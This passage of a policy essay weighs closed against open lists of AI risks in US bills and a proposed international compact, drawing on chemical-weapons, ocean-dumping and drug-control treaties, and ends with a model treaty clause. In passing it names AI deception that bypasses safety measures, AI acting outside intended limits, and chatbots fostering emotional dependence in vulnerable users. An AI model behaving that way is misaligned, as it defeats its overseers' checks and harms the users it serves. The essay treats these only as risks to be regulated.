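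A closed list can prevent officials from acting in an emergency that nobody listed. Suppose that American officials learn on a Friday that the invented trading model will make banks in thirty countries sell at once on Monday. The losses would far exceed $1 billion and the danger is imminent, but the model is following its instructions and there is no weapon or cyberattack. A judge applying the leaked draft would have to refuse an order suspending the model. Financial regulators might still be able to tell banks to stop trading, but they could not suspend the model. Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

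Even without the list of causes, the power would have three limits: the harm must be imminent, it must be large, and a judge must agree. These would already make it hard for a president to shut down a company out of spite. The list adds useful protection mainly where the harm is financial. Without it, a model that put a large software firm out of business by competing with it might count as causing $1 billion in damage, and officials could suspend it. That worry doesn't arise with deaths. If a model is about to kill more than 50 people in a way that isn't listed, it is hard to see why its developer should be protected from a court order.

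Anthropic's June framework offered a better way to limit discretion. One of its options would allow an agency to act only on four specified violations. Three are procedural: the developer did not complete the required reports or evaluations, its evaluator was not independent or qualified, or the evaluator lacked time or access. Only the fourth depends on finding a significant risk in a listed category. The agency could not add new grounds, but it could act against a company that skipped its evaluations, whatever danger they would have revealed.

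### The cost of waiting

Most regulation improves after failures, as aviation rules do after crashes. Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* presents the compact as a response to the possibility that some AI failures may leave no second chance. The pace of AI development also favours a narrow list. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly" (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Thomas Greminger, who directs GCSP, opened the compact's launch with the same concern (Greminger (2026), in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*).

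An example with invented numbers illustrates the harm done by delay. Suppose AI causes 100 points of harm a year, 70 of them from listed dangers, and a treaty prevents half of the harm it covers. Suppose also that a narrow treaty takes two years to negotiate and a broad one takes five.

| Course of action | Harm prevented in ten years |
|---|---|
| Broad treaty from year five | 250 points |
| Narrow treaty from year two, never widened | 280 points |
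| Narrow treaty from year two, widened in year eight | 310 points |
| Narrow treaty from year two, widened in year five | 355 points |

If the listed dangers cause at least about 63 of the 100 points of harm, the narrow treaty prevents more harm than the broad one over ten years, even if states never widen it. Without widening, though, it would fall behind after year twelve and prevent about a fifth less harm over thirty years.

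Critics object that a narrow agreement can use up the political will for a better one. GCSP argues instead that regimes for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps and grew. Rules can grow only if someone has the power to add to them, and the leaked bill grants little such power. Hashim points out that under the bill the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that with state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

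Amodei's own proposals soon went further than the bill, so if Congress had enacted the October text quickly, the law would already have lagged behind what its sponsor was proposing. On 30 November, about six weeks after the leak, he published an outline for legislation that included risk assessments before companies train or use advanced models internally. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes another of his rules, under which the government could block a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. That trigger compares capability with protection and does not depend on a named cause of harm. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules.

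### Sanctions and monitoring

A closed list can limit the grounds on which an authority may punish or stop a developer, the subjects it may ask about, or both. Criminal law treats these limits separately. A court can convict people only of offences that the law defines, but a coroner can investigate a death before anyone knows whether there was a crime.

The case for a closed list is much stronger for sanctions than for questioning developers. Penalizing a developer requires a rule it could have known in advance and proof that it broke the rule, while questioning one requires only a reason for concern. Governments also seem readier to agree on broad monitoring than on broad penalties. The signatories of the Paris Call plan common tests mainly for three risks, but their wording on sharing information about incidents goes well beyond those three.

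Inspectors who are allowed to ask about anything may learn how a model works, and a government will not want a rival's officials to have that knowledge. Companies have similar worries about their competitors. But these are reasons to restrict who sees the information, not which dangers inspectors may look for. Anthropic's framework already lets developers redact published reports to protect trade secrets and national security, while evaluators see the full version.

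Neither American bill clearly separates sanctions from monitoring, though the FRONTIER Act comes closer. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), very large developers would have to retain a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment, with access to unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines such a risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the duty to refer is as broad as the bill's definition of catastrophe.

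In Anthropic's draft, the short list limits the duty to warn as well as the penalties. The 72-hour duty applies to an "imminent enumerated risk", so an evaluator who discovered the trading model's flaw would not have to report it under that provision. The June framework would at least have left evaluators generally free to publish their concerns, as long as they disclosed no confidential information.

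Waslekar's register of incidents could separate the two functions internationally if its entry conditions were broad enough. GCSP suggests that a reportable incident could include the theft of a model's weights, deception that bypasses safety measures, or behaviour outside intended limits. The trading model would meet none of these conditions, because it would behave as its developers intended. The register would record the crash if it also covered any event in which AI contributed to many deaths or very large losses. Joining it would not commit a government to punish anyone.

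## Which drafting devices keep a treaty's list open, and do they work?

A treaty that punishes developers only for named failures but lets inspectors ask about anything has to state that distinction in its text. Older treaties on chemical weapons, waste dumping and drugs offer some tested wording, since their drafters faced a similar problem when chemists kept producing substances that were on no list.

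### A general ban with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and has 193 member states, treats any toxic chemical as a banned weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, applies to a chemical "regardless of whether it is specifically listed", according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention.

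The convention also has three lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors routinely check. The annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine, a common industrial chemical, is on none of them. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine still becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people, and that the criterion is also meant to cover chemicals nobody has developed yet.

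The ban is therefore open-ended, while routine checks depend on the lists. The novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed, show how slowly the lists can change. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet programme, wrote about them in a Moscow newspaper, and security officers came to his flat in autumn 1992, according to Proekt. The convention opened for signature a few months later without the novichoks on its lists. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011 but found nothing they could verify.

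Novichok nerve agents had been publicly known but unlisted for about 25 years when, in March 2018, somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second poisoning nearby with the same substance killed one person that summer. States then added the novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest schedule, the first addition since the convention came into force in 1997. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

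The delay has competing explanations. In Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*, Mirzayanov argues that the novichoks were missing from the treaty's list because Russia kept them secret. In a 2018 document published by the OPCW, Russia claimed that states that knew of the new agents did nothing because changing the text might have delayed the convention. Russia was defending itself against an accusation at the time, so its account calls for caution, but AI negotiators could easily avoid changes for fear of delay too.

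Secrecy also can't explain why the original schedule left out the carbamates, a second group of nerve agents that states added at the same time. The United States researched them during the Cold War but never made them into weapons, which Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* gives as the probable reason for the omission. Kelle traces the listed carbamates to patents that the US Army received in the 1980s, so they were in public records for about thirty years before states listed them.

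Once a state asked for a change, the procedure worked reasonably well:

- On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two families of novichoks. Russia later made its own proposals.
- In early 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the joint proposal and rejected the Russian package.
- Any member state had 90 days to object. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the full conference of member states.
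- Russia dropped one disputed group of chemicals, and in November the conference adopted the rest by consensus.

The whole process took less than 20 months, even though the main participants were accusing one another of breaking the convention. No government had started it in the previous 21 years.

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new schedule took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another novichok. Its structure combined features of two of the newly listed groups, but it was not itself listed. The general purpose criterion still covered it, so the poisoning was illegal without an amendment.

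Enforcing the convention was harder. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia four questions, and Russia replied with a mass of documents that didn't answer them. Fifty-five states repeated the request in November. Kelle reports that they had not requested a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool. Listing the substance beforehand would probably have made little difference, because the problem was getting Russia to cooperate.

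States can also leave a general clause unused because they disagree about what it covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some chemicals for law enforcement but doesn't mention sedatives that act on the central nervous system by name. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and the gas killed more than a hundred hostages. Member states took until December 2021 to agree, by 85 votes to 10, that spraying such sedatives as an aerosol was not legitimate law enforcement.

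An AI treaty can't simply copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, which depends on the user's purpose. That test would cover a terrorist who asks a model for help with a nerve agent. But nobody intends the harm when banks' trading models all sell at once, or when a chatbot makes a lonely user more dependent on it. A general clause for AI would have to refer to a model's effects instead.

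### Listing what is allowed

The London Convention of 1972 regulates the dumping of waste at sea. Its first annex lists substances that ships may not dump, such as mercury and persistent plastics, and its second lists those that need a special permit. Anything else needs only a general permit, so a waste that nobody thought to list gets the lightest treatment.

In 1996 states agreed a protocol that reversed this approach. Article 4 bans the dumping of all waste except the categories listed in an annex, and even those need a permit. The annex began with seven categories, including dredged material, sewage sludge and fish waste. Any new industrial waste is banned by default, and a government that wants to dump it has to persuade the others to add it to the annex. The older approach was slow to close gaps. Low-level radioactive waste was on the special-permit list, and states didn't adopt a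 binding ban on dumping it until 1993.

In 2006 states added carbon dioxide captured for storage under the seabed to the annex, and the change took effect 100 days later. In 2022 they voted to remove sewage sludge. When a treaty lists what is allowed, adding an item weakens the ban, so drafters who want to protect the ban should make it harder to add an item than to remove one.

The London Protocol bans dumping anything at sea that isn't on its list of exceptions, but this did not prevent disputes about scope. Around 2007, companies planned to scatter iron in the sea to grow plankton that would absorb carbon dioxide. The protocol defines dumping as disposal and excludes placing material in the sea for another purpose, if this doesn't conflict with the treaty's aims, so it was unclear whether the ban covered these plans. States passed a non-binding resolution against commercial fertilisation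 in 2008 and adopted a binding amendment in 2013. The amendment takes effect only once two-thirds of the parties accept it, and ten years later only a handful had.

The protocol, which has the stricter rule, also has fewer parties. It has a little over fifty, while the 1972 convention has 87. The protocol took ten years to enter into force, and the United States signed it but never ratified it.

A treaty could not list every permitted use of a general-purpose AI model, but it could list the risks that developers may ignore. This list would be short and limited to subjects that other agreements already cover, such as copyright, and developers would have to consider every other severe harm. Negotiators who wanted to leave out emotional dependence or market crashes would have to argue for it openly, whereas an ordinary list leaves both out if nobody mentions them.

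### Letting experts extend the list

The UN drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 also list controlled substances in schedules, and states don't need to ratify each addition. Under the 1971 convention, a government or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a substance. WHO experts assess how dangerous it is, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, can add it by a two-thirds majority. The controls apply 180 days after the UN notifies governments.

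This procedure is fast by treaty standards, but new drugs have appeared much faster. In its 2013 *World Drug Report*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted 251 new psychoactive substances by mid-2012, up from 166 at the end of 2009. For the first time, they outnumbered the 234 substances under international control. By the end of 2021 governments had reported more than 1,100, and the Commission had added about 70 of them to the schedules since 2015. Governments were reporting roughly 90 new substances a year, while the Commission was adding about ten.

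Mephedrone, a stimulant, was on sale in Europe by 2008, but the Commission did not list it until March 2015. The experts need evidence of harm for each substance, while a manufacturer can change a molecule slightly and sell the result as a new substance. The raw totals of new substances exaggerate the problem, though, because many are on sale only briefly and the WHO concentrates on the most harmful ones.

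The expert stage also protects useful drugs. China proposed controls on ketamine, which some people take recreationally. The WHO repeatedly advised against them because hospitals in poor countries rely on ketamine as an anaesthetic, and the Commission didn't list it. Experts can also recommend relaxing controls. In December 2020 the Commission followed their advice and voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the schedule for the most dangerous drugs, although other controls remained. A list can be shortened without becoming worse, but each removal should rest on published evidence and a recorded vote.

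Using an expert committee to update the list might work better for AI risk categories than for drugs, because new kinds of AI harm are much rarer than new molecules. The International AI Safety Report has added only one clear category in three editions. A committee could easily handle one or two a year, but it would fall behind if it also had to approve every test, threshold and model.

### Revision clauses in AI drafts

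The most detailed draft of an AI treaty is If Anyone Builds It's proposal to prevent superintelligence, which sets out its revision rules in *Article XIV*. The treaty's technical secretariat could change specific definitions and methods of implementation with a majority vote of the executive council. Changing the main text or the purposes of the articles would require an amendment. One-third of states would have to support considering it, and all would have to accept it. A change recommended by the council would pass unless a state rejected it within 90 days.

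| Text | Who approves a change | What one unwilling state can do | When the change applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | Executive Council, if no state objects within 90 days | Send the proposal to the full conference, which can still approve it | 180 days after notification |
| London Protocol annexes | Two-thirds of the states voting | Exempt itself | 100 days after adoption |
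| 1971 drug schedules | Two-thirds of the 53-state Commission | Apply reduced controls | 180 days after notification |
| Superintelligence treaty draft, main text | Every party | Block the change | When all have accepted, or after 90 days without a rejection |

A silence rule lets changes take effect without ratification, but under the AI draft a single objection blocks a change. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had worked that way, Russia could have kept the novichoks off the schedules in April 2019.

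The quicker route in the AI draft has a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues, who describe the same proposal, would start with an executive council of the United States and China and expand it later. They argue that the agreement will be easier to adapt if few parties have to approve changes. But a majority of two is both, so either country could block any update. Even when a rule can legally be updated, it may not be, as the EU's stalled compute threshold shows.

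The AI draft also makes it easier to change measurements than purposes. Its secretariat could lower a compute limit or redefine a training run fairly quickly, but adding a kind of harm unrelated to superintelligence would probably change a purpose and so require every state's agreement. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer works similarly. Two-thirds of its parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical for all parties, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify.

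Framework conventions set broad duties and leave the details to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas explain that these conventions also normally create a regular conference and a secretariat to negotiate the protocols. Governments therefore already have a place to discuss new dangers when they appear. However, Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. A duty to take "measures" or "develop policies" is so broad that a state can read it as permission to carry on as before.

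The promised protocol may also never take effect. Villalobos and Maas cite the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules on transport but left liability for later. States adopted a liability protocol in 1999, but 25 years later it still lacked the twenty ratifications it needed. The ozone regime did much better. States adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after a framework convention that imposed no binding limits.

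Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, borrows the ozone model but thinks AI is moving too fast to leave the restrictions for later. He would start with a compute limit and create an organisation to work out when states could safely relax it. The conditions for relaxing the limit would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and "catastrophic societal developments". The last phrase is broad enough to include the invented market crash, but the conditions would not set out what developers must test.

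After five years, the parties would have to agree on the organisation's conditions, extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A deadline like this puts more pressure on governments than a review conference, because the agreement ends if they do nothing. It also gives opponents a fixed date to work towards. Finke points out that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, was extended once, for five years, and has now expired. It would be safer to put an expiry date on the list of risks alone, so that the general duty continues if states fail to renew the list.

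The superintelligence draft provides for a review conference every three years but doesn't require the conference to decide anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention's review conferences also gave its parties a chance to update the schedules of controlled chemicals. The OPCW's advisers studied the novichoks in preparation for the 2013 conference, but the parties didn't change the schedules until after the 2018 Salisbury poisoning.

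A scientific panel, such as the UN's panel on AI through its planned briefs, could watch for new risks between reviews. The OPCW's advisers had that role but lacked the information they needed. When the OPCW asked states for material on new nerve agents in 2018, only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent scientific papers and patents that were already public. For AI, much of the useful evidence is in companies' test results and user logs. A panel that can read only published papers may learn of a risk long after the developers do.

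### Overreach and uncertainty

Critics of open wording say that it covers things nobody meant to control. Russia made this objection to the first novichok proposal, which described each of two families by a common chemical core with four variable parts, each with up to ten carbon atoms. By a calculation Kelle gives, one family contains about 300 billion molecules, not counting ring-shaped variants. Two of the parts have 880 possible forms each. The other two have 879 forms each, and since their order doesn't matter, they have 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 combinations. Multiplying 880 × 880 × 386,760 gives the total. Russia's alternative listed seven molecules from the two families.

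Russia argued, plausibly, that some of the 300 billion chemicals covered might not be very toxic. But the OPCW's advisers had found no commercial source or current use for any of the families they reviewed, so a broad description burdened industry very little. A narrow list would have been easy to evade, and the Navalny poisoning suggests that even the broad description didn't cover enough.

Broad descriptions are also harder to apply. Kelle notes that a chemist can compare a molecule with a family description, but officials without chemistry training may struggle to. For AI, phrases such as "severe harm to society" would be even harder to apply, because developers have no equivalent of a structural formula to compare with them.

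Britain had this problem with its Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016, which banned the supply of almost any substance that affects the mind, apart from listed exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because it was arguably a medicine. That autumn the Court of Appeal ruled that the Act did cover the gas when people sold it as a recreational drug. A national court ended the uncertainty after about eighteen months, but an AI treaty might have no court that could do the same.

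Open wording has also allowed governments to respond quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't mention terrorists, but the OPCW's Executive Council set up a working group on terrorism in December 2001, three months after the 11 September attacks, without amending the treaty.

The best reply to critics of open lists is to attach different consequences to listed and unlisted dangers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Chlorine is unlisted, so a factory that uses it doesn't face the declaration rules for nerve agents, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. An AI treaty could reserve penalties for named failures, since the arguments for a closed list are strongest there, and require developers to study and report a wider range of harms.

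### A model clause

The following draft combines a general duty, an indicative list, a way to report unlisted risks, and a trigger for review. The numbers are only suggestions.

1. Each Party shall require developers of covered models to identify, assess and reduce any severe harm that their models could foreseeably cause or contribute to. Harm is severe if it could kill or seriously injure many people, or do lasting, large-scale damage to public health, essential services, the economy or public institutions.
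2. The Annex names risks that developers must always test for. It does not limit paragraph 1.
3. Anyone may send the Secretariat evidence of a severe harm that the Annex does not name. Developers and their evaluators shall do so within 30 days of finding it. The Secretariat shall pass each report to the Scientific Panel, and Parties shall obtain answers to the Panel's questions within 60 days.
4. If the Panel or any three Parties give notice that an unlisted risk may be severe, the Conference shall vote within 180 days on adding it to the Annex. Until the Conference votes, developers shall assess the risk and report the results as if the Annex named it.
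5. Adding or removing a risk requires a two-thirds majority and a published opinion from the Panel. For a risk outside the Annex, Parties may penalise a developer only for failing to search, assess or report.

Paragraph 1 refers to consequences, so it covers accidents as well as misuse. It also omits the EU's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models. Paragraph 2 is based on an idea from the chemical weapons annex. Paragraph 3 is meant to give the Panel the information that the OPCW's advisers lacked. It also requires developers to look for unlisted risks, which few companies commit to doing.

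Paragraph 4 is the most contentious, because developers have to keep assessing a risk if the Conference never votes on it. Three hostile governments could exploit this by sending a stream of notices to burden a rival's companies. The Conference could reject each notice quickly, and if the abuse continued, the parties could require the Panel's support before a notice took effect.

Emotional dependence on chatbots became prominent after the first lists were written, so it can illustrate how the clause would work. Suppose the clause had been in force from January 2025, with the EU's four specified risks in the Annex. Developers would already have had a general duty to consider public health, but they might well have judged the harm too small to require an assessment. The Panel could have given notice of the risk in October 2025, when the International AI Safety Report first gave AI companions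 a heading. Developers would then have had to assess it, for example by testing how their models responded to vulnerable users over long conversations.

The Conference would have had to vote by April 2026. The evidence was still mixed, so it might have voted no and ended the temporary duty. But the UN panel's findings on chatbots and mental health that July would have justified a second notice and a vote by January 2027. By then, the delegates would have had about six months of developers' own test results.

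The clause would not have helped if the treaty's definition of "covered models" had excluded the chatbots concerned. Many companion apps can run on small open models, which a treaty limited to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would not cover, whatever its Annex listed.
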